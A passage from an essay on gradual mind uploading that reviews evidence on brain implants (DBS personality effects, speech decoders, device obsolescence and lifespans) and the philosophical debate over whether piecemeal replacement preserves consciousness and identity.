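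The sceptics reply that personality changes after surgery need not be caused by stimulation. Parkinson's itself alters personality as it progresses. The drugs that treat it can cause impulsive behaviour, and doctors often reduce them after DBS, which can bring on apathy. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the main weaknesses of the research. Gilbert himself, with John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen, reviewed more than 1,500 articles in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* and found very few first-hand studies, despite a large theoretical debate. Two of the early interview studies discussed in *Becoming more oneself?* mention no experience of personality change.

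Whether a patient's personality seems to have changed also depends on which earlier personality it is compared with. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes a study in which Thomson interviewed 11 patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months after it. Changes were most pronounced where the disease had progressed, but for some patients DBS brought back the person they had been before they fell ill. A questionnaire that compares this month with the month before surgery would record that as a personality change. The comparison is also harder because researchers have no agreed definition of personality, as the 2025 review *Deep Brain Stimulation* notes.

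Both sides have a case, but they are partly arguing about different claims. Stimulation can change mood and behaviour in some people, since the quick reversals are hard to explain any other way. No one knows how often it causes a lasting change in character. A better study would turn stimulation on and off without telling the patient or the family, then ask both about the patient's behaviour. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* describes a trial that partly fits this design. Over five months, patients tried five settings, one of them inactive, without knowing which was on, and the researchers interviewed patients and caregivers separately.

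The disagreement between Pham's patients and their relatives may be the most useful finding for gradual uploading. A team that relied only on the patient's account could miss a change that the family had noticed.

### When software finishes the movement or the sentence

Many interfaces now automate part of the task. A robotic arm can predict which cup the user wants and correct a clumsy reach. A 2025 abstract reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation describes two such "copilots" for a system that reads brain signals through the scalp. One raised a paralysed man's rate of hitting targets by a factor of 3.9. The other let him move blocks with a robotic arm, which he could not do without it.

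Whether this still feels like one's own action depends on how much the software helps. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Coyle and colleagues had a computer help people steer a mouse towards a target. Clicking the target produced a tone, and the researchers measured intentional binding between the click and the tone. People noticed even mild help, but binding persisted. It dropped significantly when the help was medium or strong.

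*Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) reports that volunteers felt less agency when a cursor didn't follow their decoded brain activity. But when their control was poor and the deviation took the cursor where they wanted it to go, they could feel strong agency over a movement that was mostly the computer's. People seem to judge authorship partly by whether they got what they wanted. This makes shared control pleasant to use, but it also means a patient could sincerely claim an action that the software had largely produced.

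Errors matter more in speech, because a sentence can be fluent and still not be what the speaker meant. Harrell's system gives its language model his recent sentences as context, which helps it choose likely words. He can replace a wrong word from a list of suggestions. In the 23,566 sentences he corrected, he changed 12.7 per cent of the words, according to Card and colleagues. In written answers published with *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor*, he says he rates a sentence "mostly correct" if at least two thirds of it is right. When he tries to fix a sentence, he gets it completely right 30 to 40 per cent of the time. He thinks most of the sentences rated "incorrect" come from his "obsession" with finding the exact word.

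He also observes that the decoder does worst with sentences of three words or fewer, because they give it little context. Short answers such as "not yet" or "stop it" often matter most when a person is giving or refusing consent.

Harrell comes up with every word himself. Bradford Smith, who also has ALS, uses a Neuralink implant with the chatbot Grok, which turns what he wants to say into polished sentences, according to a commentary from CAFE. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) argues that a system that paraphrases users or predicts their next words produces "co-expression", and that its makers should not call the result a transcript. It recommends showing users how confident the system is and letting them limit how much the model contributes. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (Sankaran, Moses and colleagues, 2023) also recommends letting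 users control when the decoder is active.

Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, distinguish a person's control over neuroprosthetic speech from their ownership of it. A tired user might approve a sentence that is close enough to what they meant, much as people sign letters someone else drafted. They own the letter in the sense that they stand by it, even though they would have written it differently.

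This is harmless once, but over years it could change the device, since speech decoders retrain on the user's own sentences. If the user keeps approving the model's phrasing, the decoder will learn it as the user's own. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that fluent output does not by itself show that a system has preserved the user's intent or authorship. It suggests asking for confirmation when the system is uncertain and measuring whether users endorse the result. A device that took over judgement would need the same checks far more often, and having to confirm every thought would be too slow to be practical.

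### Losing a device

Patients can also lose a device they have come to depend on. Rita Leggett, who had lived with epilepsy all her life, received the NeuroVista implant at 49, according to the profile *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* Its seizure forecasts worked well for her. Then the money ran out, the trial ended and the company folded. Tubig and Gilbert write that she and her husband tried to buy the device but were refused, partly because nobody would be left to adjust its settings or replace its batteries. "It was like taking away that part of myself that made me complete," she said.

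Hannah Galvin, a would-be ballet dancer who got the same implant at 22, had the opposite wish. Hers went off almost constantly, Gulf News' *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'* reports. (Gilbert's interviews were anonymous, so either woman may be among the six.)

Tubig and Gilbert also interviewed a paralysed man whose implant let him move his arm and hand. He thought that losing such a device unexpectedly would be almost as traumatic as his original spinal injury, because a person would have to work out who they were again. He avoided the worst of this himself because he knew from the start that his implant "wasn't a forever device". Expecting to lose a device seems to make the loss easier, but gradual uploading requires the patient to expect each device to be permanent.

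Evidence on removing implanted neural devices is limited. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* reviewed roughly 100 studies and found only seven that discussed identity.

Sometimes a company stops supporting an implant that people still have in their bodies. More than 350 people received retinal implants from Second Sight, the Californian company behind Argus II. It stopped making them in 2019 and nearly went out of business the next year. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris in IEEE Spectrum, describes what happened to the users. Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user, broke the processor he wore on his belt and could not get a new one from the company. He considered having the implant removed, until other patients and doctors helped him find a spare processor.

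Perk was blind again for a while, as he had been before the operation. Someone whose hippocampus or motor cortex had been replaced would have no original tissue to take over if the supplier collapsed and the device stopped working, so the effect would be the same as brain damage.

### How long implants last

Even a well-supported device wears out. Scar tissue forms around electrodes in the brain and can push neurons out of range. Wires break, connectors corrode, and bacteria can enter wherever a cable passes through the skin. Cook and colleagues (2013) reported four serious device-related complications among the 15 NeuroVista recipients in the first year, including an infection and an implant that had moved.

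The record in people with electrode grids like Harrell's is better. Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues followed 14 recipients for an average of 872 days in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System* (2023). They recorded six serious device-related problems, none of which forced a removal, and no infections inside the skull. The most common complaint was irritated skin around the socket.

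The signals from implanted electrodes also fade. *Failure mode analysis of silicon-based intracortical microelectrode arrays in non-human primates* (Barrese, Rao and colleagues, 2013) covers 78 electrode arrays in 27 monkeys. Most of the failures occurred within a year, often because of the connector. In arrays that didn't fail suddenly, the signals declined slowly, at a rate that would eliminate them after about eight years. Some human implants have lasted much longer than the average monkey implant, so eight years is a rough guide at best.

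*How to actually switch to an artificial body* allows 30 to 40 years for a brain to move its functions across. If each part lasts *L* years, a 35-year programme needs 35 ÷ *L* parts, rounded up. The number of replacement operations is one less than the number of parts, because the first part isn't a replacement.

| Part | Typical or projected life | Replacements in 35 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Electrode array, from the monkey data | About 8 years | 4 |
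| Non-rechargeable DBS generator | 3 to 5 years | 6 to 11 |
| Rechargeable DBS generator | About 15 years | 2 |

Replacing a generator in the chest is a small operation that doesn't disturb the electrodes, but replacing an electrode array requires more brain surgery. The decoder will then need retraining, because the new electrodes will sit beside different neurons.

Averages also hide the trouble caused by having many devices. In *Five-Year Safety and Performance Results from the Argus II Retinal Prosthesis System Clinical Trial* (2016), da Cruz and colleagues found that 24 of 30 people still had a working implant after five years. If a device has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each five-year period, its chance of lasting 35 years is

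0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

and the chance that five such devices all last is about 1 in 2,500. Later devices may do much better, and some people have used the same cochlear implant for more than 20 years. Still, a patient would need spares, a way to swap a device without losing what it had learned, and several surgeons willing to outlast the programme. The post on gradual remapping itself concedes that infections could become a problem with hundreds of arrays.

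A single power cut could also disable a patient's artificial eyes, ears and skin at the same time. The patient could then end up in the same state as the students in experiments described in The Conversation, whom Donald Hebb paid to lie still with most of their senses blocked. Most gave up within two or three days, when they could no longer think coherently and had begun to hallucinate.

### Adjustment at each stage

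Support has to begin before surgery. Gilbert and colleagues recommend preparing patients for changes in self-image, including welcome ones, and think it may be acceptable to refuse an implant to someone who is already struggling to accept their illness. The table covers the practical side of adjustment. Entries for stages marked with an asterisk are predictions, because there is no human evidence for those stages.

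| Stage | What the person would notice | What must be practised | Known time to adapt | Support that helps | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limbs and spinal pathway | Delays, errors and little touch | Attempting movements that the decoder can read | Same day for basic typing; weeks or months for a robotic arm | Calibration; a carer for set-up | The device can come out, but a healthy limb cannot go back |
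| Hearing | High or metallic voices | Listening to speech | Largest gains in the first months; odd pitch can last for years | Refitting the frequency bands | Partly; surgery can destroy remaining hearing |
| Sight | A small, coarse picture, or spots of light | Scanning and using the zoom | Up to a year or more with a retinal implant; unknown for a cortical one | Months of training | Partly; surgery can damage the retina or brain |
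| Touch | Contact felt in the wrong place | Gripping with the new signal | Better grip soon; wrong location unchanged after 8 to 28 months | Matching each sensor to the place where touch is felt | The user can switch it off |
| Motor cortex, cerebellum and basal ganglia* | Perhaps trouble with new skills | Unfamiliar movements and instructions | None known | Keeping the original tissue for as long as possible | No, once the tissue is gone |
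| Memory* | Gaps that appear only when something prompts a memory | Recalling the past; relearning from diaries | None known | Relatives, photographs and records | No, once the tissue is gone |
| Thought and judgement* | Possibly nothing, even if judgement had changed | Unknown | None known | Regular reports from people who know the patient well | No, once the tissue is gone |

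## Deciding whether a stage has succeeded

A surgeon can undo a replacement in the brain only while the original tissue is alive and in place. The critical decision is therefore when to remove that tissue. Before then, the team could run the device alongside the tissue, switch between the two, test the patient's behaviour, ask people who know the patient whether they notice any changes, and wait.

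### Running the device and the tissue side by side

In a parallel run, the device receives the same signals as the tissue and computes its own output, but only the tissue's output reaches the rest of the brain. Engineers compare the two outputs and correct the device. Bamford notes that Berger's team could do this with the hippocampal device in rats, because the natural connection still worked while they fitted the artificial one. A parallel run can last for years, and a faulty device does no harm during that time.

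However, testing can miss rare errors. If a device makes no serious error in *n* independent situations, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,000 perfect results, a device that meets 1,000 such situations a day could still make up to about three serious errors a day. A situation that comes up once a year on average has a 37 per cent chance of never arising in a year-long trial.

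A parallel run also can't show what happens when the brain starts to respond to the device's mistakes. Suppose the device's output is always off by a small amount *e*, and a share *g* of any error comes back to the device through the rest of the brain. The error then settles at

*e* ÷ (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.9, the final error is ten times what engineers measured in the parallel run, because the device's output did not reach the rest of the brain during that run.

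### What Moravec's button can test

Switching does let the brain respond to the device. Moravec's patient presses a button to have the program take over from a clump of neurons, and releases it to bring the neurons back. Chalmers (1995) imagines almost the same equipment in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, with a silicon circuit installed next to a neural one and a switch between them. In his main version, both circuits keep receiving signals, so each is up to date when it takes over. A real button would need this too, or the neurons would resume without any record of what had happened since the patient pressed it.

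The button's main weakness is that it tests too few neurons at once. A clump of a hundred neurons is about one part in 860 million of the brain, so the patient would probably feel no difference even if the program did nothing. The button needs a third setting that disconnects both the program and the neurons. If the patient does as well with neither, the test can't show whether the program works. The team would then have to disconnect more and more clumps together until this caused an obvious fault, and check that the programs prevented it. Moravec's surgeon removes each clump before moving to the next, so this test is never possible.

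The patient should not control the button either, since someone who knows which setting is on may feel what they expect to feel. A computer could choose between tissue and device at random and ask the patient to guess which is on. A patient who is only guessing will get 15 or more right out of 20 about 2 per cent of the time, so 15 is a reasonable threshold for concluding that the patient can tell them apart. But a patient who can identify the setting correctly 60 per cent of the time will reach that threshold in only one test in eight, so twenty guesses are far too few to show that the device and the tissue feel the same.

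Quick switching also misses faults that take time to appear. A device that prevents new memories from lasting may seem to work perfectly for an hour, so some comparisons would have to leave each setting on for weeks.

### Tests, relatives and waiting

Behavioural tests can find faults that the patient does not notice, but only in the abilities they cover. In Ölveczky's experiments, rats could still perform a practised routine after losing their motor cortex, but rats that lost it before training could not learn the routine. The tests must therefore include learning something new. Neighbouring tissue may also be performing the function assigned to the device, which is another reason to test the patient with both the device and the original tissue disconnected.

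People who know the patient can notice changes that no one thought to test for. In the Parkinson's study by Pham and colleagues, relatives saw a loss of foresight that patients did not report. But relatives may get used to a slow change, or want the operation to have worked, so it would help to also ask a friend who sees the patient only twice a year. Neither relatives nor friends can check a memory that only the patient had.

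Waiting exposes faults that develop slowly, such as a device that learns badly or wears out, but it also makes them harder to identify, because people change anyway. Bamford points out that we accept changes in an old friend over many years that would seem like an illness if they happened overnight. If the patient only has to be as similar to their old self as they would have been without surgery, the standard gets easier to meet over time. The team could partly solve this by testing the patient for several years before the first operation to learn how quickly they normally change.

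The idle tissue may change too. During the wait, plasticity could shift it to other functions or weaken its connections, which could make going back impossible. Switching back regularly would show whether the tissue still works and might help keep it working.

### How small losses add up

Suppose that each step preserves 99 per cent of some function, such as remembering names, and that the losses multiply. The share that remains is

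after 50 steps: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61 per cent

after 100 steps: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

The patient might never notice any single step.

This calculation assumes that every step affects the same function, that each removes the same proportion of what is left, and that nothing recovers between steps. It applies to a chain of regions that each pass on 99 per cent of the information they receive. If each step instead removed one percentage point of the original function, nothing would remain after 100 steps. Every function would still be at 99 per cent if each of the 100 steps affected a different one.

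A 1 per cent loss at a single stage is also more serious than it sounds. If a function is spread evenly over 100 pieces of tissue, and each device does 99 per cent of the work of the piece it replaces, the whole function ends at 99 per cent. A device that does nothing reduces the whole function by only 1 per cent, so a clinic that accepted a 1 per cent loss at each stage could approve 100 such devices in a row.

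Correction between steps changes the result a great deal. Let *F* be the share of the original function before a step, and suppose that engineers then repair a fraction *c* of the total shortfall. After the step and the repair, the new share is

0.99*F* + *c*(1 − 0.99*F*)

| Share of the total shortfall repaired after each step | Function left after 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 61% | 37% |
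| 1% | 68% | 57% |
| 10% | 92% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% |

Engineers have to try to restore the function to the patient's original level. If they compare the patient only with the previous step, and repair half of a 1 per cent loss each time, the function still falls to about 61 per cent of its original level after 100 steps (0.995¹⁰⁰).

Comparing with the original level also makes it easier to detect losses that build up over several steps. If a patient normally gets 80 per cent of questions right, a clinic would need about 40,000 questions before a step and another 40,000 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent loss of that ability, at the usual statistical threshold. If ten steps each caused such a loss, the score would fall to about 72 per cent, and the clinic would need only about 480 questions each time to detect the drop from the original level. The clinic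 must keep the original results, because nobody can measure them again later. Some losses, such as a memory held only in the removed tissue, cannot be repaired even when the clinic finds them.

### Why "I feel the same" is weak evidence

Some people with brain damage do not know that they are disabled, a condition called anosognosia. After a stroke, usually in the right hemisphere, a patient with a paralysed left arm may insist that it moves normally. When asked to clap, the patient may raise only the right hand and say that both hands clapped, or that the left arm is tired. A few people blinded by damage to the visual cortex maintain that they can see, and describe a room that is not the one they are in. These patients are not lying, because the damage has removed both an ability and the means of noticing its loss.

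A faulty device could do the same. Chalmers answers a similar worry by arguing that people who deny their blindness have impaired reasoning, while the patients in his thought experiments reason perfectly well. That is a fair defence of a thought experiment, where he can stipulate that the patient is rational, but a surgeon has to find out whether a real patient is. Anosognosia of this kind is easy to detect, because the patient claims to see but can't name the object in front of them. The team should trust a test over the patient's report when the two disagree.

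If a device perfectly copies the signals of the brain region it replaces, neither tests of ability nor the person's own reports can show whether it also produces the feelings that region did. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, illustrate this with a deliberately simple model of introspection, in which one part of the brain queries several other regions and uses their replies to judge what the person is experiencing. Suppose a surgeon replaces a region that normally produces the feeling of thirst with a chip that copies its signals. The chip sends the usual reply to the query, so the person concludes "I'm still feeling thirsty", whether or not the chip produces any feeling.

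In terms of probability, the report should change our confidence according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if experience survived ÷ chance of the report if it did not)

If a faithful device guarantees the words "I feel the same" whether or not the patient is still conscious, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who was 70 per cent confident before the operation should still be 70 per cent confident after it. A complaint is much more informative, because a faithful device would not have caused one. The team should take "something is wrong" very seriously, and treat "I feel the same" as a sign that the device is working, not that the patient is still conscious.

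### Fading and dancing qualia

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the experience would survive. Chalmers argues that qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as how red looks or how a headache feels, depend only on a system's functional organisation. This consists of the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on the system's inputs. In his view, a silicon brain with the same organisation as a human one, at a fine enough level to determine its behaviour, would have the same experiences.

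To test this, Chalmers supposes the opposite, that a silicon copy of him has the same organisation but no experience. He then imagines turning himself into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time. If his experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would take him from vivid experience to none, and someone could switch his experience on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known basic law of nature has such a sudden break.

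The alternative is that experience fades. In Chalmers's example, a man called Joe is halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. He talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his headache, but he sees only pale pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. Joe is rational, awake and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that the experience would not fade.

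The dancing qualia argument concerns experience that changes without disappearing. Suppose that Chalmers sees red where his silicon copy sees blue. Among the part-silicon systems between them, there must be two that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but see noticeably different colours, because ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue. Chalmers imagines having the silicon version of that tenth installed in his own head, with a switch. Each time someone flipped it, the apple on his desk would go from looking red to looking blue, or back. But his functional organisation would not change, so he would notice nothing and say nothing, even while staring at the apple. He thinks this is even harder to believe than the case of Joe in his fading qualia argument.

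Chalmers offers these as arguments about what is plausible in our world and accepts that they are not proof. They also don't rule out a tiny shift, such as from dark red to a slightly darker red, through steps that are each too small to notice, but he considers this harmless and unlikely.

John Searle reached the opposite conclusion in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), which Chalmers quotes. In Searle's version, a patient's experience shrinks as silicon replaces the brain. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out, "I can't see anything. I'm going totally blind," but hears their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that nothing in such a brain could produce the silent panic, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips are doing exactly what the missing neurons did. A new belief as dramatic as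 "I'm going blind" should involve some change in how the brain works. This seems right if the match is perfect, and it makes Searle's trapped patient less likely than Joe, whose experience fades without his knowing it.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, disputes the assumption that people would notice a change in their experience. If the chip sends exactly the same signals to the front of the brain as the neurons did, he sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, similarly argues that experience can change without the person being aware of it. He also reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument that replacement would preserve experience begs the question, because if experience depends on the brain's material, replacing that material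 would affect it, however odd the result.

Chalmers' best reply is that the objection would also apply to a living brain, whose molecules change all the time while its functions stay the same. If a change of material could alter experience without anyone noticing, the colours we see might be changing now. We normally dismiss that idea because we assume that we would notice. An opponent could answer that swapping one molecule for another of the same kind is much less drastic than swapping a cell for a chip, but would then have to explain which material differences matter.

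Both sides agree that if someone performed the experiment, the patient would report that nothing had changed. Chalmers says there is therefore no point in doing it, although he thinks the person who did it would become more convinced. Moravec's button can show whether a program does the work of the tissue, but even a perfect result would not settle the dispute about experience either.

### Schneider's chip test

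The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes a chip test in her book *Artificial You* (2019). As Udell and Schwitzgebel describe it, doctors temporarily suppress one small region of a person's brain and let a chip do its work. The person then introspects and reports whether any part of their experience has gone. If it has, the process stops. If not, the doctors move on to the next region. If the whole brain becomes silicon without any detected loss, Schneider concludes that silicon can support consciousness. A single failure might only mean that the chip was badly made, but repeated failures by good engineers would be evidence against silicon's ability to support consciousness.

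Schneider does not trust the word of a person whose brain is already entirely silicon, because such a person might claim to be conscious, and convince family and friends, without being so. But she trusts reports made after one small replacement, since one chip is unlikely to remove a person's consciousness or intelligence altogether. Any loss should therefore appear gradually, while the person can still notice it.

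Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that this trust has no good basis. Someone who thinks that the fully silicon person might sincerely but wrongly say "I'm conscious" should have the same doubt about the person who is 99 per cent silicon, and about the one who is half silicon. The doubt is whether the person's introspection is accurate or, for philosophers who hold that real introspection can never be wrong, whether the person is introspecting at all. The only people who need the test are those who don't already believe that silicon can be conscious, and they shouldn't accept its result. Udell and Schwitzgebel write that "gradualness is no assurance against error", and that gradual change can even make a mistake easier.

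They see a more modest use for the test. A chip that gave the right outputs by an unusual internal method might be detected when it had to work with the rest of a living brain. The test could then reassure people who think consciousness depends on particular features of how the brain is organised, rather than on what it is made of. Moravec's button would be useful for the same purpose.

### Whether silicon can do what a neuron does

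All of these arguments assume that the device matches the tissue it replaces. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that anything very different from a brain could match it. Neurons do much more than send spikes, and because of how brains evolved, the processes that handle information are intertwined with those that keep the cells alive.

One of Seth's examples is nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal and which passes freely through cell membranes instead of travelling along a fibre. A silicon neuron would have to detect it at an unworkable number of places. Another is that some spikes seem to protect the neuron from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so a chip that copied them would be copying activity that helps maintain a cell, though it has no cell to maintain. Seth argues that if such differences changed how the brain worked, there would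 be no reason to expect consciousness to stay the same.

He also describes "mortal computation", which depends on the particular hardware running it and ends when that hardware does. Ordinary software is immortal in the sense that the same program can run on any suitable machine, so it survives when one breaks. This requires constant error correction, which uses energy. Brains use very little energy, so their computations may depend on the particular tissue in this way.

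In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang (2026) takes consciousness to be a mortal computation, which needs a constant flow of energy, is shaped by the history of one particular body, and decays. On this view, an upload without those features would be pointless because it would not be conscious, while the consciousness of an upload that had them would belong to the upload ("it") and not to the original person ("me").

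Wang argues that small replacements add up to a break in identity once they cross a certain boundary. Living brains replace their own material too, but he distinguishes this from uploading because in normal metabolism the brain maintains and repairs itself, while in uploading engineers rebuild it from outside. He does not say where the boundary is, and a device that repaired itself and learned from its own history would make it harder to draw.

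Functionalists, who think that the mind depends on what the brain does rather than on its material, have several replies. Chalmers points out that if silicon cannot do a neuron's job, this does not refute his principle, which applies only to systems with the same organisation. Functionalists can also reply that if other cells matter, such as the glia that support neurons, engineers must replace their functions too. Cao accepts Chalmers' point. She questions whether a different material could have the same organisation, and says that her argument is compatible with his principle. She is more hopeful about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, where fewer of the brain's properties matter. This fits the evidence from the rat devices, each of which did one task.

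Others question the link between consciousness and life. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material give us reason to doubt that anyone can set firm limits on what could be conscious. A patient halfway through gradual uploading would be such a hybrid.

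The objection about neurons is strong against any plan to copy only their spikes. It is weaker as an argument that no device could be good enough, because a brain tolerates some variation in its own cells, and nobody knows how exact a copy has to be. People can also test the objection, because a device that leaves out something important should eventually behave differently in a long enough parallel run or a broad enough set of tests. No such test exists for experience. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theoretical neuroscientist, said in an interview with the McGovern Institute that no theory of consciousness is complete enough to justify trusting any measurement of it. Even a measurement that worked for human brains might not work for machines.

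### Gradual replacement and copying

Even if the patient were conscious at the end, they might not be the same person. Many people think that gradual replacement preserves a person, while scanning a brain, destroying it and building a copy does not.

The best-known argument for gradual replacement comes from Chalmers. In Wang's account of it, Dave₀ is the original person, Dave₁ is the same man after engineers have replaced 1 per cent of his brain, Dave₂ is the same man after 2 per cent, and so on up to Dave₁₀₀.

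1. Each Dave is the same person as the next one.
2. If every step preserves identity, so does the whole series.
3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ is Dave₀.

It is hard to say which step in a gradual replacement would kill the patient. Almond (2006) describes a patient whose brain cells are dying. At each hospital visit, doctors replace a few of them with newly grown cells that behave in the same way, and Almond asks whether there is any point at which the patient has effectively been killed. But a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a very different result. Similar reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, since removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

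Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy deserve the same verdict. They assume that both work perfectly and produce artificial brains that are identical down to the last atom. They then link the two through an intermediate procedure that replaces all the biological neurons with artificial ones at the same instant.

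Instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance. Even in-place replacement moves each neuron's function by 10 to 100 microns, because an artificial neuron cannot occupy the same space as the cell it replaces. For 86 billion neurons, these jumps add up to at least 860 kilometres. Wiley and Koene see no sensible place to draw a line between a safe jump and a fatal one, which counts against the view that a copy across the room is a different person because the mind would have to jump there. They also reject the idea that identity fades gradually with distance, so that a copy two metres away would be less "you" than an identical copy one metre away.

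Instant and gradual replacement differ only in speed, and even gradual replacement would be fast. Engineers would have to replace about 10,000 neurons a second to finish in 100 days, or a million a second to finish in one day. If a slow procedure preserves the person and a fast one does not, there must be either a critical speed or a range of speeds that produce someone who is partly the original. Wiley and Koene find both ideas arbitrary and conclude that speed makes no difference. They reject the comparison with heaps of sand because everyone agrees that a heap differs from a grain, while the question here is whether the results of slow and fast replacement differ at all.

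They add that both procedures should count as survival. They think of a person as more like a novel than like the paper it is printed on, and two copies of a book contain the same novel. If the original brain also survived, they would say that one person had split into two, each with an equal claim to that person's past.

The case for continuity starts from the stream of consciousness. The patient can be awake throughout gradual replacement, with each moment of experience leading to the next, whereas in scan-and-copy the stream stops and another begins elsewhere. Wiley and Koene reply that nobody has explained why the stream should survive a slow replacement but not a fast one when the final brains are identical. Dreamless sleep and anaesthesia are also a problem for this view, because they seem to interrupt the stream, yet people wake up as themselves.

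A better case for continuity relies on history. A forgery could match a painting atom for atom and still not be the one the artist painted, because it was made differently. Personal identity might also depend on history, so two identical brains could have different claims to be the patient. At every stage of gradual replacement, most of the working brain was already there the day before, whereas in scan-and-copy none of it was. A defender of continuity can say that this overlap is what matters, and that distance and speed matter only because they affect it.

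Wiley and Koene do show that going slowly does not help by itself. If a surgeon replaced the whole brain with parts that never had time to work together with the old ones, taking ten years instead of a day would achieve little. But their assumption that the results are identical doesn't settle whether history matters, and a defender of continuity can accept a vague boundary here, just as people accept that no exact number of grains makes a heap. The practical difference is clearer, since only the gradual procedure leaves a chance to undo a mistake.

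Bamford asks why anyone should believe an upload who claims to be the earlier patient any more than a person today who claims to be Florence Nightingale reborn. Evidence about how much information the procedure transferred would help, but he thinks the claim ultimately depends on whether the person and society accept it. Acceptance may be how a court would decide who owned the patient's house, but it would not reassure a patient who wanted to know beforehand whether they would still exist after the procedure.

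### When to proceed, pause or reverse

A team could use the following questions before removing any tissue. It would proceed only if every answer was yes.

| Question | If the answer is no | Does it depend on a philosophical view? |
|---|---|---|
| In the parallel run, does the device differ from the tissue no more than the tissue differs from itself on different days? | Pause and retrain the device | No |
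| Does the patient do worse with both disconnected? | Pause and test a larger area | No |
| Does the patient do as well with the device as with the tissue, including on new tasks? | Reverse | No |
| Is the total loss since before the first stage within the agreed limit? | Reverse, or repair the earlier devices first | Partly: someone has to choose the limit |
| Do the patient and people who know them agree that nothing important has changed? | Pause and investigate; reverse if the change goes away with the tissue switched back in | Partly: someone has to decide what is important |
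| Has the device worked for the whole waiting period, and can the tissue still take over? | Keep waiting, or restore the tissue | No |
| Would a device that does this tissue's work also preserve the experience that goes with it? | Stop before this stage | Yes |
| Would the person at the end still be the patient? | Stop before this stage | Yes |

The limit on total loss has to be strict. If a patient will accept losing 5 per cent of an ability over 100 steps, each step can reduce it by only about 0.05 per cent on average. No clinic could measure that loss after one step, so the clinic would have to keep comparing the patient with the original results and stop when the total loss came close to the limit. A patient should be able to go back at any point, even if every test looks good.

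The last two questions matter a great deal for the cortex, but hardly at all for an arm or a cochlea. A functionalist who believes that a gradual copy is still the same person can answer yes to both and rely on the tests. Someone who agrees with Seth might accept artificial limbs, eyes and ears but refuse any replacement of the tissue that supports experience, however well the device performed. Someone who agrees with Wang would refuse even if the result were certain to be conscious.

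The patient should answer these two questions before the first operation on the cortex and write the answers down. Later, the devices would be helping to make the decision, and a patient whose judgement had changed might approve a stage they would once have refused.
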